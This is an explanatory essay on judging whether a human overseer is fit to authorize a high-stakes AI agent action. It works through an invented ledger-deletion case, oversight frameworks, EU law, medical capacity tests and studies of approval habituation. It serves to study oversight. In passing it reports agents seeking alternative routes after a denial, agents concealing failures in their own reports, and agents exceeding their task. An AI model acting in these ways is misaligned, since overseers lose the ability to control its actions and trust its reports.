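# Judging whether a human overseer is fit to authorize a high-stakes AI action

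## What a human approval of an AI action is for

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. One form of oversight applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as running commands or moving money, as well as producing text. Many agents ask a person, the overseer, for permission before taking a step with serious or irreversible effects. This permission is called an authorization, or approval, and the action does not go ahead without it. Approvals matter most for high-stakes actions, which could do large harm, especially harm that nobody can undo or that falls on other people.

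The log records the same approval whether the overseer was half asleep or wide awake, but the two differ in their fitness to authorize. An overseer is fit to authorize an action if they are in a state, at that moment, to make that particular decision well enough for the approval to count. How well they must decide depends on the purpose of the approval.

### How an approval request works

An agent that has been tested before release still needs to ask for human approval. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that developers build agents to work flexibly, without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every possible sequence of actions beforehand, let alone test them all. Somebody has to judge the actions while the agent is running. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the agent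 must therefore be able to pause before a consequential action, give structured information to a human decision-maker, and resume only on an explicit, recorded decision.

Many actions never reach a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate with three stages. Deny rules first block dangerous actions unconditionally. Allow rules then let low-risk actions through to limit the number of prompts, and the rest go to the human. The gate sorts actions by reversibility (whether they can be undone) and impact (how much damage they would cause if wrong).

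A single approval can also cover more than one action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, reports that two coding agents, Copilot CLI and Codex, distinguish approving once from granting broader permission for a session or longer. The overseer may also learn very little from the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent execute whatever code the script contains.

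### An invented case

This case and its figures are invented. At 02:40 an agent at a payments company asks the on-call manager to approve deleting the live customer ledger and rebuilding it from a backup. The agent says this must happen within 30 minutes. The manager has been awake for 19 hours and has approved 60 requests this shift. The manager could instead freeze new payments, which is reversible and costs the company $10,000 an hour. A rested manager arrives at 06:00. The rebuild has a 5% chance of being a mistake, and a mistake would cost $10 million.

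Freezing payments is a holding action, a reversible step that limits damage while the real decision waits. Holding until 06:00 would cost about $33,000. Approving every such rebuild unread would cost, on average, 5% of $10 million, or $500,000. Setting those two numbers side by side makes waiting look better than it is, however, because the rested manager may miss the mistake too. What the company buys by waiting is an improvement in the catch rate, the share of harmful requests that an overseer refuses:

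expected saving = $500,000 × (rested manager's catch rate − tired manager's catch rate)

The freeze becomes worthwhile once the rested manager's catch rate is about 7 percentage points higher. This assumes that the freeze keeps things stable until morning, that neither manager refuses a rebuild the company needs, and that the company knows the 5%, which in practice it would have to estimate.

### Error, answerability and permission

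That calculation treats the approval purely as a check on error, as does much of the research. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity aimed at sufficiently mitigating risk, and proposes judging its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, an approver who never refuses anything contributes nothing, however senior they are.

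An approval also makes someone answerable. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) give accountability as an ethical reason for oversight, separate from the practical reason that people can catch faults. If the ledger is lost, customers and directors can ask the manager to explain the decision. But this arrangement can be abused. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) discusses Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technological system. An exhausted manager's name in the log gives the company somebody to blame, but that manager may not be able to explain the decision.

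Approval also gives the agent permission. The ledger belongs to the company, and the agent has no right to destroy it without the company's consent, which the manager gives by approving. Mitchell and colleagues trace this role to the debate on autonomous weapons, in which a human must authorize consequential actions, and say the duty to prevent unintended harm comes from aviation. *Let the Agent Do It?* observes that an agent can respect every permission boundary and still exceed the task, so a manager who approves a rebuild has not approved everything the agent could do with the same access.

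An approval may serve some of its purposes without the others. A junior engineer who notices that the backup is faulty has caught an error but cannot give the company's permission. If a director signs without reading, the company has given permission, at least in form, but the director has not checked for errors.

### Authorized, trained, informed, fit

Approval systems often treat a single login as evidence that a person is authorized to decide, trained for the decision, informed about the request, and currently fit to decide. But these conditions change at very different speeds. Authority changes when the company edits its on-call list, training changes over months, and information changes with each request. A person can become unfit to decide within one shift.

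In the ledger case, the on-call list settles whether the manager has authority, and a training record would help establish whether they are trained. Whether they are informed depends on whether the prompt and surrounding systems show how old the backup is, which payments have arrived since, and why the limit is 30 minutes. But a manager with authority, training and information may still be unable to weigh those facts after 19 hours awake. Doctors make a similar distinction when they assess whether a patient can make a particular decision at a particular time.

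It is easy to confuse an uninformed overseer with an unfit one. A manager who approves an action without grasping its consequences may have received a bad approval prompt, or may be too tired to take in a good one. Rewriting the prompt helps in the first case but does little in the second, where somebody else should make the decision.

### The four conditions of Sterz and colleagues

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that the main objective of oversight is to mitigate risk. It proposes four conditions for an effective overseer, each of them necessary and all four together sufficient: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Several later frameworks build on this account.

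Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An overseer who can only watch lacks it, as does one who is given a pseudo-option, such as a stop button that does not work. The European Union's TechDispatch gives an example from Poland, where advisors in the public employment service could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a denial. The manager's refusal therefore has causal power only if it blocks every route to deleting the ledger, including those that the prompt does not mention.

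Epistemic access means that overseers have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". This knowledge need not be perfect, but it must cover what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. A manager who understands databases thoroughly but does not know about the payment freeze therefore lacks important knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents can give misleading accounts of their behavior, including reports that conceal failures, so the agent's own summary is a weak source for what the overseer needs to know.

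Self-control is the condition that depends most directly on the overseer's state at the time. A person has self-control if they can choose any course of action open to them and follow through. This requires a sound state of mind and the ability to stay focused on the task. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person can lose self-control through severe sleep deprivation, the influence of substances, an active seizure, or a job so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. Acting quickly does not by itself rule out self-control. On their account, a worker still has it when they hit the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot would have injured a colleague.

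Finally, an overseer has fitting intentions if they want to mitigate risk, with due regard for users and others whom the system affects. Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, shows what happens without them. According to the European Union's TechDispatch, staff had the theoretical power and the understanding to override the automated debt notices, but management wanted volume and many employees processed notices without proper review.

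Sterz and colleagues chart what helps and hinders each condition, and they mark exhaustion as a threat to epistemic access and fitting intentions as well as self-control. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it oneself, threatens the same three. Time pressure threatens epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power, such as when the overseer has only a split second to override the system. The ledger request at 02:40 may therefore threaten all four conditions at once. The chart is conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues call for empirical research on parts of it. A company can use it to see where problems might arise, but not to estimate how much trouble to expect.

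Their account also connects the check on error with answerability. They argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. A manager too exhausted for self-control is therefore no longer morally responsible, at that moment, for stopping a bad deletion. Someone else in the company, such as the person who planned the shifts, may still be responsible, because the account allows several people to share responsibility. Sterz and colleagues caution against applying their notion of responsibility to law.

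The original paper treats effectiveness as a matter of degree. It takes "effective" to mean effective enough for the context and deliberately leaves open how much is enough. The difficulty of setting a threshold shows in how others read the paper. Faas and colleagues interpret self-control as, for example, not being fatigued or drunk, whereas the paper refers to *severe* sleep deprivation. After 19 hours awake, the manager has very likely failed the stricter standard already, but whether that fails the original one is debatable.

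### What the later frameworks add

Gaube and colleagues split the overseer's work into monitoring and intervention. Successful monitoring requires that the relevant cues are available and that the overseer detects them and interprets them correctly. Successful intervention requires "oversight capability", which covers authority, skills, willingness, awareness of the situation and coordination with others, and "intervention feasibility", which covers the effort, cost, urgency and risk of stepping in. Feasibility is a useful addition because an alert, well-informed overseer may still find it too difficult or risky to refuse. In the ledger case, the freeze makes refusal feasible. Without it, the manager would have to choose between a risky rebuild and a ledger that the agent says cannot wait.

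The overseer's momentary state has only a small place in this framework, as a deficit of attention that can impair the detection of cues. Gaube and colleagues' template for documenting oversight covers the personnel's abilities, authority, responsibility and intentions, all of which an organization could record weeks before the approval.

The European Union's TechDispatch lists the belief that operators are able to do the task as a flawed assumption. It warns that they may not be in the right psychological or cognitive state to take control, especially in high-stakes or unexpected situations. It recommends changes to the job and the tools, with clearer interfaces, enough time for review, and healthy working hours. Mitchell and colleagues go further and want organizations to train people to recognize signs of fatigue and to rotate them to protect their attention. They also complain that governance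 frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically meet the demands on them at each decision point.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act supports that complaint. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text with the 2026 amendments, providers must design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can effectively oversee them. Providers must supply each system in a form that lets overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, except in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement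 is disproportionate under the law. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organizations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union amended the Act in 2026, partly because technical standards were late, and postponed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but they rewrote the general duty to promote AI literacy among staff, which now expressly does not require anyone to guarantee a specific level of literacy in any individual. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management,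 with the rest still in development.

Neither article sets a test of the overseer's state at the moment of decision or mentions sleep, illness, alcohol or hours on shift. Two exhausted verifiers could satisfy the biometric rule as written. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that Article 14 singles out automation bias when exhaustion and motivation would need attention too. A court might still read a requirement of fitness into the word "effectively", or into the "support" that Article 26 requires, but it would have to set the standard itself. Even that requirement might not apply to the payments company, since an agent that maintains a ledger may well fall outside the high-risk classes. If the agent fell inside them, a trained on-call manager with authority to refuse could meet the express requirements for overseers even at 02:40.

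## Setting the standard with the medical test of capacity

Hospitals face a similar problem whenever a patient who is ill, frightened or drugged has to accept or refuse treatment. Doctors and courts ask whether the patient has decision-making capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. The patient's answer stands if they have capacity, and otherwise somebody else has to decide.

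The abilities that make up capacity come in degrees, but the verdict is yes or no. How much ability a person has is a question of fact, but *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* (den Hartogh, 2015) argues that whether it is enough to let the person's decision stand is a value judgment. A company that borrows the test therefore has to decide in advance which abilities its overseers need and how much of each.

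### The four abilities

The best-known list of the abilities that make up decision-making capacity comes from the psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum. As Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen (2013) describe it in *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, appreciate what it means for their own situation, reason with it, and express a choice. A person can be found to lack capacity if any one of these abilities is too weak, so excellent reasoning does not make up for a failure to understand.

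A patient facing an amputation shows understanding by explaining, in their own words, which leg the surgeon will remove and what may happen if it stays. In the ledger case, the manager should be able to explain that the agent will delete the live customer ledger, that a backup will take its place, and that payments made since the backup may disappear.

Appreciation is harder to see, because someone can describe a risk accurately without believing that it applies to them. *Mental Capacity, Decision-Making and Emotion Dysregulation in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa* (van Elburg, Danner and colleagues, 2021) attributes diminished capacity in severe anorexia mostly to distorted appreciation. A patient may know that starvation kills and still not feel that "This risk applies to me". Similarly, a manager may agree that the deletion is permanent but handle the request like the 60 before it, as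 though nobody's account balance depended on it. Conversation does not always reveal the problem. Hindmarch and colleagues quote a warning that depressed patients can often give rational-sounding explanations for their choices, and a tired manager may also fluently justify a decision they have barely absorbed.

Reasoning means weighing options against each other. A patient so frightened of a needle that they can think of nothing else cannot weigh an operation against its alternatives. The manager has to compare the risk of a mistaken rebuild with the harm the freeze causes, and say what would change their decision. The person must then express a choice, which *High-Risk Patient Refusals in the Prehospital Setting*, a paper on emergency care, takes to mean communicating it clearly and consistently. A heavily sedated patient cannot do this, and a manager who taps "approve" only to silence an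 alert has not done it, even if the log records an approval.

Clinicians can score these abilities with a structured interview, but the score does not determine how much ability is enough. English law divides the abilities slightly differently. It requires that a person be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision (Kim, Kane and colleagues, 2021, *Broad concepts and messy realities*). An overseer's test should also list retention separately, since a manager who has forgotten the age of the backup by the end of the prompt cannot weigh it.

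### The Mental Capacity Act 2005

The English test comes from the UK Parliament's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales. The Act requires others to assume that a person has capacity unless somebody establishes that they lack it. The burden of proof falls on whoever doubts the person's capacity, so patients do not have to pass an examination before they consent.

Under the Act, capacity is assessed for one decision at one time. This follows a 1995 proposal by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to ask whether a person could decide "on the matter in question" and "at the material time". A patient may be able to choose lunch but not brain surgery, or to decide about surgery at noon but not at midnight. By this standard, an overseer cannot be certified once as fit for all later decisions. At 02:40 the manager may be fit to approve a server restart but not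 the deletion, and a finding that they are unfit then does not apply that afternoon.

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires "all practicable steps" to help a person before anyone treats them as unable to decide. Its official notes suggest putting the person in comfortable surroundings, or involving an expert who can help them express their views. Help for the manager could be a plain summary of the request, with the age of the backup on one line, or a call to a database engineer. If the manager still cannot explain the deletion with this help, the prompt is probably not the cause.

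Finally, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision". Refusing a treatment that most people would accept does not by itself show that a patient lacks capacity.

### Temporary loss of capacity

Before the Act, English courts had dealt with patients who were normally capable but had perhaps lost the ability to decide for a few hours. The Court of Appeal's *Re T* (1992) concerned Miss T, a young woman who was 34 weeks pregnant and developed severe pneumonia within days of a road accident. Her mother was a committed Jehovah's Witness, but Miss T had never joined the faith. After time alone with her mother, she told staff that she did not want a blood transfusion. She was in severe pain and taking pethidine, a narcotic painkiller. The midwife gave her a refusal form without reading or explaining it, and Miss T, in Lord Donaldson's words, "simply signed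 blindly". Her condition worsened, and by the time the doctors wanted to give her blood, she was sedated on a ventilator and they could not ask her again.

Opinions of the patient's state that night conflicted, even those from the same doctor. He told the trial judge by telephone that she had been drowsy, detached and not fully rational, and the judge allowed the transfusion. At a full hearing two days later, the doctor said that she had been capable of understanding the form. The judge then found that she had had capacity, but that her refusal did not cover a situation in which her life was at risk. The Court of Appeal agreed that the transfusion was lawful, and Lord Donaldson thought the evidence would have justified finding her incapable. Because opinions of a person's state can conflict this much, a company would do better to assess its overseer while the decision is still open than to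 reconstruct the overseer's state from a log afterwards.

Lord Donaldson also said that shock, severe fatigue, pain and drugs can temporarily remove or reduce capacity in someone who normally has it. He added that a refusal applies only within its true scope and fails if it rests on a false assumption. Staff had wrongly reassured Miss T that there were other ways to replace blood. By the same reasoning, a manager who approves a rebuild from last night's backup has not approved one from last month's.

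Five years later, the Court of Appeal's *Re MB* (1997) dealt with a patient's sudden panic. Miss MB was 40 weeks pregnant with a baby in the breech position, and her doctors put the risk to the child at 50%. She wanted a caesarean and signed the consent form more than once, but she was terrified of needles and kept refusing the anesthetic. She eventually agreed to be anesthetized by mask, but when she saw the mask on the operating table, she pushed it away.

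A psychiatrist who had seen her about an hour earlier had no doubt that, away from the procedure, she understood why she needed the operation and consented to it. In the operating theater, he said, fear had made her unable to weigh information and choose. The Court of Appeal heard the case that night and found her "temporarily incompetent". The next morning she signed another form and cooperated fully, and the surgeon delivered a healthy boy.

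The judgment sets a demanding standard for incapacity, under which fatigue or pain must be so strong that the person is unable to decide. Panic and indecision may be evidence of incapacity but do not amount to it, and fear of an operation can be a rational reason for refusing one. Nineteen hours awake is therefore a reason to examine the manager, but does not by itself show that the manager is unfit. The court did not specify how much fatigue would meet the standard.

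### Whether the test should tighten with risk

Lord Donaldson wrote in *Re T* that "the more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required," and *Re MB* repeated the principle. On this view, often called a sliding scale, a patient might be capable of choosing between two similar antibiotics but incapable of refusing life support. Bioethicists have argued about it since James Drane defended it in 1984. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) reviewed 41 works on the question. Of these, 22 supported a higher threshold of ability for riskier decisions, 12 supported requiring stronger evidence that the patient meets the threshold without raising it, and 7 supported neither approach.

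Drane reasons that an assessor can err by shutting a competent person out of a decision or by failing to protect an incompetent person from a harmful one. As the possible harm grows, failing to protect becomes the worse mistake, so the assessor should require more ability. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue that this sliding scale better balances self-determination and well-being, and add that people already judge competence this way in ordinary life.

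Some psychiatrists interviewed for *Difficult Capacity Cases* described doing so. In one case, a first assessor judged a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing unable to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then explained that the risk of choking on certain foods was lower than the team had thought, and a psychiatrist found the woman able to decide. The assessor had also changed, so the lower estimated risk may not fully explain the different judgment.

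Mark Wicclair objects that assessors who want to protect people from themselves will set the threshold arbitrarily high. If assessors can keep raising it until a patient fails, the rule that doctors must respect a competent patient's choice doesn't protect patients. He also suspects that riskier decisions seem to need more ability because they are often more complex. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert argue that the sliding scale confuses whether a person is competent with whether others should respect the decision. They think agreement with a confused legal tradition is a poor reason to adopt a misleading definition.

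For AI agents, complexity cannot be the whole explanation, since a single short command can delete a ledger. Culver and Gert's objection is harder to dismiss, but it depends on how one defines capacity. Berens and Kim found support for the sliding scale in all 12 works that weigh ability and risk in a single step, but in none of the 7 that assess ability first and then decide separately whether the person's choice should prevail.

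Commentators also disagree about whether the threshold for capacity under the 2005 Act depends on the consequences of the decision. *A Clinician's Brief Guide to the Mental Capacity Act*, by Brindle and colleagues, says that it partly does. A reviewer of the book replied that this is arguably contrary to the Act, but accepted that the word "merely" in the rule on unwise decisions may let assessors take consequences into account.

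For overseers the case for a sliding scale is much stronger, because most of the objections concern paternalism, which means overriding people for their own good. The payments company is protecting its customers and itself from the manager's decision, and it can put a price on both of Drane's mistakes. Wrongly standing the manager down costs about $33,000 in frozen payments. Wrongly accepting the manager's yes loses the better catch rate of a rested colleague. How much better the colleague must be to justify waiting depends on the stakes:

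break-even difference = cost of the freeze ÷ (5% × cost of a mistake)

In the ledger case, the improvement in the catch rate needed to justify the freeze rises from 7 percentage points to about 67 if a mistake costs $1 million, and falls below one if it costs $100 million. If a mistake costs less than about $670,000, no improvement could cover the cost of the freeze. A slight doubt about the manager can therefore justify waiting when the stakes are very high, but a serious doubt may not when they are low.

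Whether the company demands more ability or stronger evidence of ability makes little difference in this calculation, because low ability and doubtful ability both reduce the catch rate it can expect. Culver and Gert's distinction is still useful for the records, because the company can decline to act on the manager's approval on the grounds that nobody could confirm enough about the manager's ability at 02:40, without recording that the manager was incapable.

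### Approving and refusing

On a sliding scale, the same patient might be competent to accept a life-saving operation but incompetent to refuse it, because refusing is usually riskier. Buchanan and Brock accept this asymmetry, and Brock defends it by arguing that the two answers come from different reasoning. Wicclair finds it unacceptable.

Den Hartogh, who thinks that risk should count, agrees with Wicclair here. A patient has or lacks the authority to choose between the options, so incapacity that invalidates a refusal would also have invalidated consent. Doctors investigate capacity more often after a refusal, because a patient who accepts the recommended treatment rarely gives them a reason to. For patients, it seems right that the same test should govern consent and refusal, even if refusal prompts more questions.

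However, questioning mainly those who refuse is dangerous, because people who request an assessment hoping for consent can conveniently attribute a refusal to incapacity. In *Re MB* the court reviewed five earlier urgent applications to operate on pregnant women without their consent. The judges had found the woman incapable in four, and in the fifth nobody appears to have raised the question of capacity. In one case the obstetrician considered the patient fully competent, but the judge, who had "the scantiest information", decided otherwise. The patient then changed her mind and agreed to the operation.

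An overseer's approval is usually more dangerous than a refusal, so a company should examine approvals. If it copied hospital practice, it would instead question the managers who disagreed with the agent's proposal, including those who had caught an error. On den Hartogh's reasoning, an unfit manager has no more authority to refuse than to approve. But the agent needs valid approval before it can delete the ledger, and it lacks that after a refusal, whatever state the manager is in. A refusal should therefore stop the deletion immediately, and a fit person can review the refusal later.

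This works only while waiting is reasonably safe. If an agent asks to shut out an intruder who is emptying customer accounts, refusing could do as much harm as approving, so both answers need the same test. The same might be true of the ledger decision if the company had no way to freeze payments.

### Where the comparison with patients fails

Den Hartogh defines capacity as the set of abilities needed for decisions about one's own life. English law lets a competent patient refuse treatment for reasons that are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent", in the words of *Re T*. An overseer has no such right, because the manager does not own the ledger and customers may bear much of the loss. The company can ask for reasons and overrule a bad decision even when the manager is fit. The Act's protection for unwise choices therefore supports only a limited point here, that a bad approval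 does not prove the manager was unfit, since rested people make bad decisions too.

The presumption of capacity is also weaker for overseers. Den Hartogh gives two reasons for it: nobody could investigate every decision, and people can treat one another as moral equals only if they begin by assuming competence. The practical reason applies to overseers and justifies accepting routine approvals without an examination. The moral reason is much weaker for someone who holds a role on behalf of others. Asking a manager to show that they understand a request to delete the ledger does not deny their standing as an adult, any more than testing a pilot's eyesight does. For high-stakes actions, the company can reasonably reverse the presumption and require evidence of fitness before it accepts an overseer's approval.

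Unlike a patient, an overseer can also be replaced. *Contentment is not consent* (Wells, 2026) describes consent as a legal power that only a person with capacity can exercise. Someone else may lawfully authorize treatment for a patient who lacks capacity, but this is not the patient's own consent. The manager's power, by contrast, comes from the company, which can give the same power to a colleague.

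Wells was criticizing a 2026 UK Supreme Court ruling that adults who lack the capacity to decide on their care can still validly consent to confinement by expressing contentment with it. The court reasoned that a person with basic awareness has meaningful views about their own living conditions. Wells replies that contentment is a state of mind, not the exercise of a power. Even if the court is right about confinement, its reasoning does not support relying on approval from a willing but exhausted overseer, because the manager's contentment with the request is no evidence that the backup is sound.

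A proxy, who makes decisions for a patient, is a closer medical counterpart to an overseer. Proxies have less freedom than patients to accept risk. According to *Proxy consent to clinical research participation*, they should almost never enroll a person who cannot consent in research that carries more than minimal risk, unless it offers that person a benefit at least comparable to the risk. Overseers also accept risks on behalf of others, which is another reason to hold them to a higher standard than a patient who risks only their own health.

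If the company has a replacement available, standing an overseer down by mistake usually does less damage than wrongly taking a decision away from a patient. But suppose there is no replacement, the tired manager would still catch 40% of bad rebuilds, and the system lets the agent proceed if nobody answers within 30 minutes. Removing the manager would then cost the company, on average, 40% of $500,000, or $200,000 per request. A company in a hurry might also be tempted to call a stubborn manager unfit. Standing an overseer down should therefore start the payment freeze and never count as approval.

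### What else a valid yes requires

A capable person's approval can still be worthless, for instance if they haven't read the request. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) lists nine criteria for valid consent in systems where software agents act for people. Singh uses the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's ideas to group them, treating consent as a social act, a mental act, and something that must be justified in its setting. The right-hand column applies the criteria to the ledger.

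| Aspect of consent | Criterion | In the ledger case |
|---|---|---|
| Social act | Visibility | The manager communicates the approval, and the log records it |
| Social act | Free will | Nobody coerces the manager |
| Mental act | Capacity | The manager is mentally fit to decide |
| Mental act | Cognition | The manager intends to approve the deletion |
| Mental act | Attention | The manager is thinking about this request |
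| Mental act | Truth | The manager's beliefs about the backup are true and complete |
| Setting | Statutes | The company's rules allow this manager to approve this action |
| Setting | Power | Whoever seeks the approval does not dominate the manager |
| Setting | Honesty | Whoever seeks the approval does not mislead the manager |

Fitness to authorize corresponds most closely to capacity, cognition and attention. Listing attention separately is useful because a test of the manager's abilities may not show whether they are using them. Miss T might have been able to understand the refusal form, but she signed it without reading it. Freedom from pressure is a separate matter, since a rested and attentive manager can still be under pressure.

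Singh criticizes the "notice and choice" approach to online privacy, in which a company discloses its terms and asks users to click to accept. People accept whatever terms they see because the terms are complex and non-negotiable. An approval prompt that shows a technical command and a button invites the same response.

Singh's criteria are for consent, ideally from everyone an action might harm, and were not designed for overseers. Singh's example is an agent that shares a photograph of its user with friends. The company's customers have not consented to the deletion, and the manager can give permission only on the company's behalf. Singh also presents the criteria as a basis for research and gives no way to measure attention or any of the others.

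### A written standard for the ledger case

The company could adopt the following standard for irreversible actions on the live ledger. It adapts the four abilities and, unlike the law on patients, requires reasons.

Before a yes to the deletion counts, the on-call manager must be able to do all of these things at the time of the request:

1. Explain in their own words what the agent will delete, what will replace it, which payments could go missing, and that nobody can undo the deletion.
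2. Say whom a faulty backup would harm, and recognize that this request concerns the live ledger.
3. Compare the rebuild with the payment freeze, give a reason for preferring the rebuild, and name a fact that would change their mind.
4. Keep the relevant facts in mind while deciding, and state the decision in a sentence that names the action.

If the manager cannot do one of these things, the company first offers help, such as a clearer summary or a call to a database engineer, and freezes payments if that takes too long. If the manager still cannot do it, their approval does not count. Any freeze stays in place, and the decision passes to the fallback approver, who takes over when the first overseer is unfit to decide. A refusal stops the deletion even if the manager is unfit. A finding that the manager is unfit applies only to this request. An approval covers only the action the manager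 described, and it lapses if an important fact behind it proves false.

The manager at 02:40 might meet this standard, despite 19 hours awake and 60 approvals. But "the agent says we have 30 minutes" would not be an adequate reason for preferring the rebuild, because it repeats the prompt and leaves out the freeze. For a rebuild of a test copy that anyone could restore, the company might only require the manager to say what the command does.

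## Checking how many approvals the overseer has already given

By the time the agent asks to delete the ledger, the manager has approved 60 other requests. Giving that many approvals may reduce the manager's attention, which Singh lists as a separate criterion for consent, though it does not obviously impair the manager's ability to understand or reason. A company can check its own logs for signs of reduced attention before it asks the manager any questions.

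### The swapped command

The most direct evidence comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes this coding agent. It describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, but none of these commands ever ran.

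Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that decides on actions in the user's place, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Auto mode did as well in long sessions as in short ones, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognize.

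With this many testers, chance cannot explain the low overall rate, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 16%. The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain. Anthropic did not report how many testers got past 50 prompts or whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have included more testers who were careless from the beginning. In that case, part of the decline was due to who was in the group, not to the effect of 50 prompts on each person.

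The testers also risked little, because they weren't working on their own projects. An on-call manager who would have to explain a lost ledger has more reason to read the prompt. Anthropic was also justifying a decision to make auto mode the default, and a poor human score helped its case. So a company should not take 13.6% as an estimate for its own managers.

Even in that announcement, Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, a description that fits the ledger rebuild. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully. In testing, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorized. Personal review does better only if the reviewer is far more careful than the testers were.

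Records of ordinary use support the experiment's finding, though less clearly. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click by reflex, but an ideal overseer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless. The comparison with plans is more informative, because users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may often reject a plan because they want something built differently rather than because they see a danger, but they evidently consider it before answering.

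Many users also avoid approval prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Managers may do the same if their company sends them too many prompts.

### Why people stop reading

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. A manager who has seen 60 harmless prompts has learned that little depends on reading them. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners about permissions. About a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default. Just under half believed that they read requests carefully, but the true share may well be lower because people were describing themselves.

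In the same survey, 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so a manager who clicks through 60 restarts might still stop at a deletion. But the manager would first have to notice that the request was a deletion, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command.

Time matters as well as repetition. People get worse at detecting things during long periods of monitoring, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) reports that a review of occupational studies found performance deteriorated within 5 to 15 minutes of starting a task, in settings that included air traffic control, healthcare and nuclear plants. Among lifeguards, the decline appeared after as little as five minutes. Experience and working memory affected the size of the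 decline but did not prevent it.

Sharpe and colleagues argue that employers should change how they design jobs, and they acknowledge the main objection, that laboratory findings do not always carry over to real work. Experienced operators can sometimes compensate with their knowledge of the situation. Also, unlike a lifeguard, who watches a pool where nothing happens for hours, a manager has to respond to every prompt. Responding may help the manager stay attentive for longer, or it may become automatic.

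Bad requests are also rare, which makes them harder to catch. In visual-search experiments, including some that imitate airport baggage screening, people miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear. They stop searching sooner and more readily decide that nothing is there. This is partly a sensible adjustment. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, an overseer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time, and careful reading almost never changes their answer.

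Automated filters can make this worse. A person who reviews only what a good filter lets through sees fewer dangerous requests and may be poor at recognizing those that remain. In Anthropic's experiment, human testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, about 5%. Sending the person the actions that the filter blocks avoids the problem of rarity. Claude Code does something close to this by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

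Suspicion may fade quickly after an AI visibly fails. In a laboratory study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks, and in others the checks visibly failed. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. They fixed 12 of 24 when the defect came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. That last group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The drop is consistent with the accounts of several of the 12 AI users the researchers had interviewed beforehand. One recalled being "snapped" out of inattention by a citation to an article that did not exist.

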